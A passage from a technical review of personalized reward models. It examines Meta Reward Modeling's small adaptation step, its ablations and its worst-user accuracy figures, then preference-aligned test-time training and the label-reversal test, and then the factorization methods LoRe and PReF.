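The inner loop starts at $w_0$ and changes only the weights, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the support set. The outer loop computes the loss of the adapted rewards on the query sets and updates both $w_0$ and the basis functions. Adapting to a new user requires only the inner loop. The system stores that person's two weights and can use the resulting reward to rank responses. Cai and colleagues measured only how well MRM predicts choices; they did not use the rewards to train a language model or generate text.

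Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes how confident the predictions are, but not which response scores higher. Two weights therefore give each user only one degree of freedom in ranking, the balance between the two basis functions. If a person's taste isn't a mixture of the two, more gradient steps on these weights won't capture it.

### One step worked by hand

Suppose the starting weights are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a new user picks one of two responses. The chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one on the first basis function and 1 point lower on the second, so the score differences are $d = (1, -1)$.

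The starting model sees no difference between the responses, because $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$, so it gives each a 50% chance. The gradient of the loss $-\log\sigma(w \cdot d)$ is $-(1 - \sigma(w\cdot d))\,d$, which here is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

$$(0.5, 0.5) - (-0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0)$$

The user's choice has shifted all the weight to the first basis function. For a query pair with differences $(0.8, -0.6)$, the gap before the step was $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$, and the model gave the preferred response a probability of 0.52. After the step, the gap is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. If the user had picked the other response in the support pair, the weights would be $(0, 1)$, and the model would give the preferred response in the query pair a probability of only 0.35.

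The outer loop now improves the starting weights. At the adapted weights, the gradient of the query loss is about $(-0.25, 0.19)$. Accounting for how the starting weights affect the inner step reduces it to about $(-0.14, 0.08)$, because the inner step already moves the weights in the right direction and leaves less for the starting weights to correct.

The same update shows how the basis functions could come to represent different tastes. This user's second weight is now 0, so the scores on the query pair train only the first function. Another user with weights of $(0, 1)$ would train only the second. Over many users, each function could come to fit the preferences of the users whose weights on it are high.

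### How far the real step moves

The published settings make the step far smaller than in this example. Cai and colleagues take one inner step at a rate of 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on Reddit TLDR. Their equations describe an ordinary gradient step, but they implement it with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each gradient. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first step, both averages come from a single gradient $g_k$, so its size cancels out:

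$$\Delta w_k = -\alpha\,\frac{g_k}{|g_k| + \epsilon} \approx -\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On PRISM, each weight therefore moves by at most 0.001. From $(0.5, 0.5)$, the step would lead to $(0.501, 0.499)$, and the probability on the query pair would rise from 52.50% to 52.53%.

One Adam step moves each of the two weights up or down by a fixed amount, so it can produce only four personal reward models, however many users there are, except when a gradient is almost exactly zero. The correction in MAML's outer gradient also nearly disappears, because moving the starting point slightly doesn't usually change the sign of a gradient. And if the starting weights are of ordinary size, all users train the two basis functions in almost the same proportions, so training does little to make the functions specialize.

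The step could still matter if the basis scores are very large. On any pair, it changes the gap by at most $0.001\,(|d_1| + |d_2|)$. To raise a probability from 0.52 to 0.69, as in the worked example, the absolute values of the two differences would have to add up to about 700. Training could produce such scores, with the two functions almost canceling at the starting weights. A step of 0.001 would also matter more if the starting weights were very small. Cai and colleagues don't report the scale of the scores or the learned weights, but they have released trained models, so anyone could check both.

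*Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)*, the page for the released PRISM model, confirms that evaluation uses one gradient step at 0.001. A usage example on the page takes five steps, which would still move each weight by only about 0.005.

Cai and colleagues report that MRM's accuracy on unseen users rises steadily as they supply more examples. This counts against the idea that adaptation does almost nothing, since extra examples could not help if adaptation had no effect. Under a single Adam step, more examples can help only by correcting the direction in which a weight moves, so a steady rise would suggest that this direction matters more than the worked example implies. The ablation table does not compare each adapted model with the same model at its starting weights, which would measure the benefit directly.

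### About one comparison to learn from

The inner loop also has very little data on PRISM. Cai and colleagues put 10% of each user's training comparisons in the support set and 90% in the query set. On Reddit TLDR, with 100 comparisons per labeler, that leaves ten for the inner loop. Their PRISM data has 1,287 users, with an average of six dialogues each. Half of the dialogues are for testing, so about three per user remain for training.

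The paper doesn't report how many comparisons these dialogues produce. Cai and colleagues follow the set-up of Bose and colleagues, who report an average of 3.84 training examples per seen user. Ten percent of that is less than one comparison, but MRM may build its pairs differently. Kirk and colleagues report an average of 3.4 turns per PRISM conversation, so one comparison per turn would give about ten for training and one for the support set. Participants also rated up to four responses in the opening turn, which makes up to six pairs. Using all of these and one pair from each later turn would give about 25 comparisons, with two or three in the support set.

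With a single support comparison, the Adam step adds 0.001 to the weight of each basis function that scored the preferred response higher and subtracts 0.001 from the other weights. The weights move by the same amount whether the user chose carefully or by accident.

New users may get a larger support set, because the paper describes adapting to all of a new user's training data. But the published evaluation command also sets a "validation ratio" of 0.9, which may mean that the system holds back nine tenths of the data for new users too.

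### Giving more weight to users with high loss

Averaging the loss over users favors common tastes, as it does in pooled training. Cai and colleagues counter this with a robust personalization objective. After the inner loop, they compute each user's query loss $L_i$ and set a threshold $\tau$ so that a chosen share $\rho$ of users in the batch lies above it. The outer loop then minimizes

$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right) L_i$$

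The weight is close to 1 for users whose loss is well above the threshold and close to 0 for users whose loss is well below it. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how abruptly the weight changes. In the main experiments, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 and a batch contains two users. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold is halfway between them, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so the user with the higher loss counts one and a half times as much as the other.

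With only two users in a batch, a user counts as "hard" if they are harder to predict than one other randomly chosen user. Larger batches give a better idea of who is hard to predict in the whole population, and accuracy for the worst 10% of users improved as the researchers raised the batch size from two to eight. But overall accuracy fell steadily, so they chose two.

In tests with eight users per batch, focusing on the hardest 10% of users worked worse than focusing on the hardest half, even for the worst-served users. Noise could explain this. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a user's loss may be high because of unusual tastes or inconsistent answers. Extra weight helps only with unusual tastes. If a user chose at random, no model could bring the expected loss below 0.69, but the objective would keep giving that user extra weight.

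The paper also writes each user's loss as a sum over comparisons rather than an average. Taken literally, this makes users with more comparisons look harder to predict.

A very small $\gamma$ performed worse than dropping the easier users altogether, even though the formula approaches that rule as $\gamma$ shrinks. Cai and colleagues suspect that the reweighting changes the size of the gradients. This could happen near the threshold if the training code differentiates through the weights as well as the losses, because the slope of the weight there grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$.

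### Results with the same embeddings

Cai and colleagues compare MRM with a pooled model and several personalization methods, averaging results over 20 random splits of the users. Most of the baselines use embeddings from the first version of Skywork-Reward. The results include MRM with those embeddings and with embeddings from a newer version. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, and the two Reddit TLDR columns differ in the number of training comparisons per labeler.

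| Model | Skywork version | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 | Reddit TLDR, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, no further training | 1 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-Reward, no further training | 2 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Pooled model | 1 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| GPO | 1 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 1 | 64.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | 1 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| MRM | 1 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
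| MRM | 2 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

With the same embeddings, MRM's accuracy is 0.5 points higher than the pooled model's on PRISM and 1.0 and 1.2 points higher on Reddit TLDR. The paper's headline improvement of 1.4% on PRISM is relative, and it compares MRM using newer embeddings with baselines using older ones. The absolute improvement is 0.9 points, of which 0.4 came from changing the embeddings. The statistical significance marks in the results also apply to the version with newer embeddings. The experiment did not test the pooled model with the newer embeddings, but a later rerun in *PerSPL* used them for both models on Reddit TLDR and found a larger lead for MRM.

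The 0.5-point lead is probably not due to chance in how the researchers divided the users. Overall accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between divisions, and each reported figure is an average over 20 divisions. But every division uses the same people and comparisons, so these results don't establish that the lead would hold for a different population.

Most of the improvement over the original Skywork model comes from simply training on the dataset. Pooled training raised PRISM accuracy by 4.9 points, from 59.5% to 64.4%, and MRM added another 0.5 points. The other personalization methods in the table did not improve on pooled training on PRISM. MRM's accuracy was nearly the same for seen and unseen users, at 64.8% and 64.9%, so it adapted to people outside the training data with no measurable loss of accuracy.

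### What the ablations isolate

The ablations remove one part of MRM at a time. The scores below are for unseen users and match the PRISM results with the older embeddings.

| Version | All users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| Without the robust objective | 64.5% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| Without basis functions | 63.8% | 37.2% | 42.8% | 52.5% |
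| Without meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% | 51.4% |

Removing meta-learning causes the largest drop, 1.8 points, and Cai and colleagues conclude that the learned starting point is essential for adapting to users from few examples. However, the version without meta-learning trains each user's weights independently and scores 63.1%, below the pooled model's 64.2% for unseen users. Fitting separate weights to so few comparisons made predictions worse, and LoRe's nearly identical result suggests the same. MRM may do better mainly because its single small step keeps each user's weights close to the shared starting weights. An ablation that gives all users the same weights and leaves the rest of MRM unchanged would show how much of the benefit comes from the starting point and how much from adapting it to each user.

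The version without basis functions replaces the weighted sum with a single small network, and the inner loop updates the whole network. Adam can move each parameter by the same fixed amount, and thousands of tiny changes in the same direction can add up to a large change in the score. That could explain why this version also performs worse than the pooled model.

Changing the number of basis functions gives a better indication of how much MRM personalizes. With only one, a user's reward is $w\,\phi(x,y)$, and changing $w$ can't alter any ranking unless $w$ changes sign. A step of 0.001 can do that only if $w$ starts very close to zero, so the model ranks responses the same way for practically everyone. Cai and colleagues report that adding a second function brought only a slight improvement and that adding more brought no noticeable gain. Either two functions capture most of what can be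 learned from the data about individual taste, or the small inner step makes little use of any of them.

The robust objective raised average accuracy by 0.4 points and accuracy for the worst 10% of users by 0.7. For seen users, the gains were 0.3 and 0.4. The worst-user figures have standard deviations of about one point across the random divisions, so it is hard to tell whether the objective helped these users more than it helped the rest.

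### Are the worst-served users unlucky?

MRM averages 37.9% accuracy for the tenth of users on whom it does worst, while guessing would get 50%. Cai and colleagues point out that earlier methods fall below chance for the hardest PRISM users, but MRM does too. Taken at face value, the figure means that MRM has learned the opposite of what these people want.

The way these users are selected offers another explanation. Cai and colleagues rank people by their accuracy on the test comparisons, then average the lowest scores from those same comparisons. On a short test, that average falls well below the overall average even if everyone has the same ability. If 1,000 people each guessed ten coin tosses, for example, the lowest-scoring hundred would get only about 23% right.

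To see how much of the figure this could explain, suppose that MRM has a true accuracy of 65% for every user and that each user has ten independent test comparisons. The binomial distribution then gives the scores that chance alone would produce.

| Users | Reported, seen | Reported, unseen | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Worst 20% | 43.4% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
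| Worst 50% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 52.8% |

Chance alone reproduces all three reported levels to within about half a point. The three matches all depend mainly on how widely the scores are spread, so they are not independent evidence. Real differences between users, combined with longer tests, could produce the same spread.

The answer therefore depends on the number of test comparisons per user, which Cai and colleagues don't report for PRISM. The test half of the data has about three dialogues per user, like the training half. One comparison per turn would again give about ten, and chance could then explain the result without real differences between users. Four comparisons, close to Bose and colleagues' average for training, would be hard to reconcile with the result, because chance alone would push the worst tenth down to about 21%. With 25 comparisons, chance would lower them only to about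 48%, and the remaining ten points would need another explanation.

Even 25 comparisons per user would provide less information about each person than that number suggests. Several comparisons from one conversation share a prompt and often a response, so one unusual conversation can cause several errors. Users also have different numbers of comparisons, and those with the fewest are most likely to have extreme scores. Both effects increase the role of chance. Ten comparisons per user is the most plausible estimate, and if it is right, the 37.9% figure is not evidence that MRM serves some people worse than others.

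A fairer test would use half of each user's test comparisons to identify the users for whom MRM is least accurate, then measure its accuracy for those users on the other half. Accuracy would rise to about 65% if the low scores were due to chance, but stay low if MRM really predicts these users' preferences poorly.

Reddit TLDR is a better dataset for this question. Each labeler has about 1,900 test comparisons, so chance shifts a labeler's measured accuracy by only about one percentage point. Cai and colleagues report that the accuracy of earlier methods dropped sharply for the hardest labelers here too, and that MRM did better for them. Those drops can't be sampling noise, but the worst tenth of the 20 labelers is only two people. A low score may also mean that a labeler answered inconsistently rather than that the model failed to learn an unusual taste.

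## Test-time training, and whether models read the labels in a user's examples

Two people with opposite tastes can answer the same four questions and produce support sets that differ only in their labels, so a model has to use the labels to adapt to each person. In a September 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether in-context reward models do this and found that they mostly don't. They proposed preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which builds the labels into the way the model adapts.

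### The label-reversal test

The researchers trained reward models based on two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with four of the user's comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of these comparisons, left the prompts and responses unchanged, and had each model judge the same new pair again. The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that changed.

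Reversing a label doesn't always change the correct answer, but the users are simulated and follow known rules, so Wang and colleagues could check each case. They kept a reversal only if at least one simulated user fitted the altered support set and every such user preferred the other response in the new pair. The flip rate would be 100% for a model that followed the labels perfectly and 0% for one that ignored them. The in-context models averaged 14.05%.

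The result is easiest to interpret on UF-P-2, where the two simulated users disagree about every pair. Reversing all the labels in a support set therefore replaces one user with the other while keeping the questions the same. The Qwen model changed its prediction in only 6.83% of these cases. A model that rarely changes its predictions can't do much better than the pooled model's 50%. On new prompts, the in-context models scored 53.3% with Qwen and 51.9% with Llama.

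Kim and Kim had used a similar swap to diagnose VPL, but they looked at the encoder's hidden vector. Wang and colleagues looked at the final prediction, so their test also detects a model that encodes the labels but doesn't use them.

### High accuracy in training

On UF-P-2, adding the examples raised accuracy on the training data from 48.44% to 97.06% with Qwen and from 49.55% to 99.81% with Llama. The models were therefore using the examples, but in a way that did not work on new prompts.

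Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts. A label is a small piece of text next to a long response, and a model may not reliably connect the two. The content of the past prompts and responses, such as which questions the user had answered, is easier to use.

The set-up suggests how a model could predict training choices from the questions alone. Each training sample combines a user and a target pair with four comparisons from a pool of 100. There are about 3.9 million possible sets of four and only 7,516 training samples, so nearly every sample has its own set, which a model could use to identify it. If the same target pair occurs once for each user, the model could memorize that response A wins when the history contains one set of questions and response B wins when it contains another. It could do this without using the labels, and what it memorized would not help with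 a new prompt.

This explanation assumes that each sample keeps the same four comparisons throughout training, which the paper doesn't specify. If the explanation is right, part of the problem comes from the training data rather than from in-context adaptation itself. Pairing each training comparison with several support sets, which VPL's encoder needed, might then help in-context models too.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by instructing the Qwen model, during both training and testing, to pay explicit attention to the labels and infer from them what the user likes. On UF-P-2, the flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98%, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. On UF-P-4, the flip rate fell from 20.82% to 8.17%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. They conclude that the difficulty may be intrinsic to in-context adaptation, but one failed instruction to a model with half a billion parameters is weak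 evidence for that.

Reward models without personalization learn shortcuts too. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) alters training texts without changing their meaning, measures how far the model's preference shifts, and gives less weight to the comparisons with the largest shifts. These shifts are the opposite of the failure in the label-reversal test, where the prediction stays the same when it should change.

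### Memorization in meta-learning

Meta-learning researchers had already described a model that solves its training tasks without adapting. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that suggests prescriptions. Each patient is a task, the current symptoms are the query, and the patient's responses to earlier prescriptions are the support set. If the system can recognize a training patient from the symptoms, it can memorize what that patient needs and ignore those responses. It will do very well on the training patients, but no better on new ones than a model trained on everyone's pooled data.

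Yin and colleagues call this complete memorization and define it by

$$I(\hat{y};\, S_u \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $x$ is the query. The equation means that, for a given query, the prediction doesn't depend on the support set. In their experiments, both MAML and conditional neural processes, a relative of the encoder methods, often ended up memorizing, and on some new tasks they did little better than guess.

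Memorization is possible when a single function can solve every training task. Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive when no single function can solve them all, as with two users who always choose opposite responses. Singh and colleagues cite Yin's paper to explain why FSPO's simulated users need enough structure to rule out such shortcuts.

However, mutually exclusive tasks force a model to use the support set, but not necessarily its labels. The in-context models don't meet the definition of complete memorization, because the examples doubled their training accuracy on UF-P-2. Their failure is closer to what *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) calls learner overfitting, in which a model uses the support set successfully on the training tasks but in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. On UF-P-2, their use of the support set didn't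 even carry over to new prompts from the same two users.

Rajendran and colleagues counter both kinds of overfitting by randomizing labels. They apply the same random change to a task's support labels and query labels, so the model can answer the query only by inferring the change from the support set. In one test on Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, MAML had to sort images into five numbered classes after one example of each. It reached 30% accuracy when every class kept its number throughout training and 43% when the researchers reshuffled the numbers within each group of five.

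For preferences, one could reverse all of a user's labels, in both the support set and the query set, half of the time. The same questions would then appear with opposite answers, so the model couldn't predict the labels from the questions alone. Wang and colleagues don't report trying this. With real people it would have a serious drawback: half of the users in training would prefer invented facts and useless answers, and the model would lose what it had learned about tastes that nearly everyone shares. Yin and colleagues make the same point about prescriptions, which nobody can assign to symptoms at random. Their remedy penalizes the amount of task information in the shared weights, which pushes the model to get it from the support set.

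### How P-TTT uses a label

P-TTT changes how the label enters the computation. It belongs to test-time training, a family of methods that update some of a model's weights while it processes an input. Researchers call the updated weights fast weights and the rest slow weights. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach as two nested loops. The inner loop learns from a single input, and the outer loop trains the model so that this learning improves its final prediction.

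The fast weights in P-TTT are part of the transformer's MLP blocks, which process each token separately after the attention layers. An MLP block turns a token's vector into a longer vector $k$, then multiplies $k$ by a matrix $W$, the down-projection, to get a vector of the original length. P-TTT adapts $W$ in one of every six layers. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) had already used the same matrix to store information from the text a language model is processing.

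For a new user, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on each comparison in the support set. An attention mask keeps the chosen and rejected responses from influencing each other.
2. Take the vector $k$ at the last token of each response, $k^+$ for the chosen one and $k^-$ for the rejected one. The last token can attend to everything before it, so its vector can summarize the whole response.
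3. Update the matrix:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

4. Repeat the update for every comparison to get the user's own matrix $W_u$, and remove the comparisons from the input.
5. Score each new response with the shared weights, except at its last token, where the model uses $W_u$.

In the update, $\eta$ is the step size, which is 0.5 in the experiments. The reward head is the final layer, which turns the model's internal vector into a score. The vector $v$ comes from the reward head through a linear projection and represents a direction associated with higher reward. After the update, the model moves responses that resemble the chosen one further in that direction, and responses that resemble the rejected one further in the opposite direction.

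The outer loop uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss on a target pair outside the support set, with the scores computed from the user's matrix:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+; W_u) - r(x,y^-; W_u)\big)$$

The outer loop trains all the parameters of the language model. This training is essential because the update formula is the same whether $k^+ - k^-$ reflects the user's taste or an accidental difference between two texts. The outer loop has to shape the vectors so that their differences predict other choices.

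### A reversed label in numbers

Suppose that $k$ has two entries and that the user chose a response with $k^+ = (2, 1)$ over one with $k^- = (1, 2)$. Let $v$ and the reward head both be $(1, 0)$, and let $\eta = 0.5$. The change to the matrix is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose two new responses, A and B, have $k = (3, 1)$ and $k = (1, 2)$. The update changes A's score by $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ and B's by $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$, so A gains 1.5 points relative to B. If the user had made the opposite choice, $k^+$ and $k^-$ would swap and every entry of the matrix above would change sign, so A would lose 1.5 points relative to B.

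Whether reversing the label flips the prediction depends on the initial scores from the shared weights. If those scores put A ahead by 0.4, the original label raises the lead to 1.9, which gives A an 87% chance of being the preferred response. The reversed label puts A behind by 1.1, which gives it a 25% chance. If A started 2 points ahead, it would stay ahead with either label.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a model with one transformer block, reversing all the labels exactly negates the change in the score gap. The real models, however, adapt several layers with further computation between them, and some of the tests reverse only part of the support set. P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%, compared with 14.05% for the in-context models.

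The proof also shows why this update can't use the fingerprint shortcut. The reversal wouldn't change a correction that depended only on which questions the user had answered. But the reversal flips the sign of every correction this update makes, so such a correction could only be zero.

### An inner loop without backpropagation

Each update in P-TTT is a gradient step on an inner loss,

$$L = -\,v^\top W (k^+ - k^-)$$

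which is lower when $W$ moves the chosen response further along $v$ than the rejected one. Normally, a gradient step on a network requires backpropagation, a second pass that works backward from the loss through the layers. This loss is linear in $W$, so its gradient is $-v(k^+ - k^-)^\top$ whatever the current value of $W$. The system gets $k^+$ and $k^-$ from the forward pass and can write down the new matrix directly. Backpropagation takes place only in the outer loop, before any new user arrives. A linear loss also has no second derivatives with respect to $W$, so the costly correction in MAML's outer gradient disappears.

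*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), a later paper with the same main title, distinguishes most test-time training from meta-learning by what the inner loop learns from. In conventional meta-learning, the inner loop learns from a whole dataset, so the outer loop needs a collection of datasets. In that paper, the inner loop learns from a single sequence, and the outer loop is ordinary supervised training. P-TTT counts as meta-learning under this distinction because its inner loop learns from one person's labeled comparisons and its outer loop needs such comparisons from several people.

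Because the gradient never depends on $W$, the updates simply add up:

$$W_u - W = \eta\, v \Big(\sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\Big)^\top$$

The vector $v$ is the same for everyone, so the model retains only the sum in brackets about each person, one vector for each adapted layer. Wang and colleagues criticize embedding methods for compressing a user's preferences into a single vector, but P-TTT also compresses them, though into longer vectors. The inner loss has no minimum, so every further comparison counts as much as the first. Twenty comparisons that point in the same direction would move the weights five times as far as four. All the experiments use four comparisons, so they don't test whether the step size would suit longer histories.

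Multiplying the sum by a new response's vector $k$ shows that the adapted matrix compares the new response with each past one, then adds $v$ in proportion to their similarity if the past response was chosen and subtracts it if it was rejected. This is a form of linear attention, a simplified version of the attention that transformers use to read a prompt. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein et al., 2026) shows that a broad class of test-time training designs reduces to this form. P-TTT is thus more like in-context adaptation than its changing weights suggest. Its main advantage is probably that the label sets the sign of each response's contribution, so the model can't use a past response without also using its label.

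### Accuracy against the other methods

Wang and colleagues trained every method on the same two backbones. The table gives percent accuracy on new comparisons, averaged over three runs, with Qwen results before the slash and Llama results after. PLUS summarizes the user in text and puts the summary in the prompt. SPL is Kim and Kim's improved version of VPL.

| Method | How it adapts | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
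|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | It doesn't | 49.9 / 49.9 | 58.4 / 58.5 | 48.8 / 50.0 |
| In-context reward model | Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 51.1 / 56.0 |
| PLUS | Text summary in the prompt | 51.8 / 51.4 | 58.9 / 58.7 | 50.7 / 50.8 |
| GPO | Separate module | 50.5 / 50.8 | 55.4 / 56.6 | 50.3 / 50.1 |
| VPL | User vector | 50.2 / 50.2 | 57.7 / 58.6 | 50.1 / 50.0 |
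| SPL | User vector | 52.7 / 50.6 | 58.8 / 59.2 | 50.2 / 50.1 |
| MRM | Gradient step on a few weights | 69.6 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 62.3 | 58.2 / 57.4 |
| In-Place TTT | Fast weights, language-modeling loss | 50.3 / 50.3 | 52.7 / 52.8 | 50.1 / 49.5 |
| P-TTT | Fast weights, preference loss | 75.4 / 74.5 | 64.0 / 64.6 | 61.3 / 62.5 |

P-TTT scored highest in all six combinations of dataset and backbone, beating the best other method by 3.9 points on average. MRM came second in five of the six. MRM scored 70% on UF-P-2, far above the pooled model's 50%, so it does adapt, at least in this set-up, despite the doubts about its small gradient step.

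MRM and P-TTT both take a gradient step on a preference loss. In MRM, too, reversing a label reverses the direction of the step. The methods that take the comparisons as input have to learn what a label means, and most of them barely improved on the pooled model. This pattern supports Wang and colleagues' explanation.

The weak results for some baselines may have another cause, however. Poddar and colleagues reported 74.8% for VPL on their version of UF-P-2 with GPT-2, an older model, about the same as P-TTT's result here. Wang and colleagues used the original code and tuned each baseline as its developers recommend, yet VPL scored 50.2%. Kim and Kim had also found that VPL easily loses its personalization. If the training samples keep the same support sets throughout, encoder methods could learn the fingerprint shortcut, just as the in-context models did. The table therefore shows that P-TTT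 learned from data on which other methods failed, but it doesn't rule out personalizing with a user vector.

The ablations, all with Qwen, tested the two main design choices. When the researchers replaced the preference loss in the inner loop with the language-modeling loss of In-Place TTT, accuracy fell to the level of the pooled model: 50.1% on UF-P-2, 58.2% on UF-P-4 and 50.0% on PersonalLLM. When they updated and applied the fast weights at every token instead of only the last one, accuracy fell to 59.5%, 50.2% and 53.7% respectively. On UF-P-4, this was eight points worse than the pooled model. Keeping the comparisons in the input alongside the fast weights changed accuracy by less than half a point on each dataset.

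P-TTT was also faster than the two alternatives that Wang and colleagues timed. It scored a batch of 32 samples in 2.4 to 4.7 seconds. The in-context model took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long because it reprocesses the user's comparisons for every response. Fine-tuning the whole model on the user's comparisons for three steps took 6 to 10 times as long as P-TTT. This ratio overstates the difference in everyday use, since the researchers fine-tuned from scratch for every sample, even when several came from the same user. They report no timings for GPO, VPL or MRM, which also avoid reprocessing the full text of the comparisons for each response.

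### Small models and simulated users

Both backbones are very small (0.5 and 1 billion parameters), and earlier work suggests that larger models are more likely to follow the labels in a prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested several model families on classification tasks and reversed a growing share of the labels in the prompt. In many families, the large models' accuracy dropped as they followed the reversed labels, while the small models' accuracy hardly changed. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same pattern in further tests. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. These models had no special training on such prompts, so it isn't true in general that in-context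 learning ignores labels.

*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* comes closer to personalization, with tests in which the feedback history in the prompt determines which of two responses is better. Off-the-shelf models did poorly, but fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better. A larger in-context reward model might therefore have a much higher flip rate than 14%.

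All the users are simulated, and only PersonalLLM includes any who were not used in training. Wang and colleagues combine the results for those 20 users with those for the 100 training users, so it is unclear how well P-TTT adapts to a new person. The simulated users also never label a comparison wrongly. P-TTT would give a real person's mistaken label the same weight as a correct one, and with four comparisons a single error could cancel a quarter or more of the evidence.

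Wang and colleagues did not test a policy trained with FSPO, so their finding does not yet apply directly to one. FSPO keeps drawing new support sets during training, which would make fingerprints much less useful. It also uses a 3-billion-parameter model and, in Roleplay, far more users.

Roleplay offers a different shortcut, though, because its trait-specific questions, such as one from a woman about breast cancer screening, reveal something about the user even without labels. The questions in the study with real people may do the same, since Singh and colleagues matched them to each participant's demographics. FSPO could owe part of its success to such clues, and reversing the labels would show how much. A first check could compare the response each participant saw with the one for exactly opposite choices. Both responses may already exist, because a diagram of the study's interface appears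 to show that the researchers generated responses in advance for every possible pattern of choices.

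## What the methods assume users have in common

A model can predict a new user's choices from other people's choices only if their tastes are related, and each method makes its own assumption about how. The assumption is most explicit in LoRe, PReF and PAL, which fit a common structure to many users' comparisons and then estimate each new user's position in it. These methods have no outer loop, so they don't train that second step.

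### LoRe: shared scores with personal weights

LoRe borrows from collaborative ranking, a technique for recommender systems. Imagine a table $P$ of rewards with a row for every user and a column for every item. Most entries are unknown because each person has compared only a few items. Collaborative ranking assumes that the table has low rank, which means that it factors as

$$P = WR$$

where $R$ contains a few rows of basis scores and $W$ contains each user's weights on those rows. With two rows, two numbers determine everything a user likes.

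For a language model, an item is a prompt together with a response, and there are far too many of these to give each a column. Bose and colleagues therefore replace $R$ with a network $\phi$ that takes any prompt and response and outputs the basis scores. In the simplest version, $\phi$ is one linear layer on top of a frozen reward model. Training fits this layer and the weights $w_i$ of all training users together:

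$$\min_{\phi,\,\{w_i\}} \; \sum_i \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D_i} -\log\sigma\Big(w_i^\top\big(\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big)$$

Dividing by $|D_i|$, the number of comparisons from user $i$, gives every user equal influence. For a new user, LoRe keeps $\phi$ fixed and fits only the weights to the support set, using the same loss.

LoRe computes its training loss on the same comparisons that determine the weights. Its training never simulates a new user with nine comparisons, so it doesn't favor basis functions whose weights are easy to estimate from little data. MRM's query sets push training toward such functions.

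LoRe also requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so a personal reward is a weighted average of the basis functions' scores. If every basis function ranks response A above response B, LoRe predicts that every user prefers A. A few careless answers from a new user can't reverse this prediction, but LoRe will also be wrong about anyone who actually prefers B.

### PReF: free weights and chosen questions

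PReF (personalization via reward factorization) uses the same weighted sum but lets the weights take any size and sign. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) starts from data in which several users label the same pairs of responses, and arranges the labels in a matrix with one row per user and one column per pair.

Fitting the weights and the base functions together is difficult because the model multiplies one by the other, which creates many local minima. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on the random starting point. They therefore initialize both from a singular value decomposition of the label matrix, which extracts its strongest patterns, and then refine them with the Bradley–Terry loss.

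Even then, the solution isn't unique. Doubling every base function and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does any invertible mixing of the base functions with a matching change in the weights. A penalty on large weights settles the scale. Names such as "conciseness" or "warmth" for individual functions are interpretations, since another equally accurate solution could divide the same tastes differently.

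Once the base functions are fixed, estimating a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. PReF then chooses each question in light of the user's earlier answers. Let $d_s$ be the difference in base scores between the two responses in question $s$, and let $\lambda$ be the current estimate of the weights. The matrix

$$H = \sum_s \sigma'(\lambda^\top d_s)\, d_s d_s^\top + \beta I$$

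measures how much the answers so far have revealed in each direction, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The next question should have the largest value of $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$.

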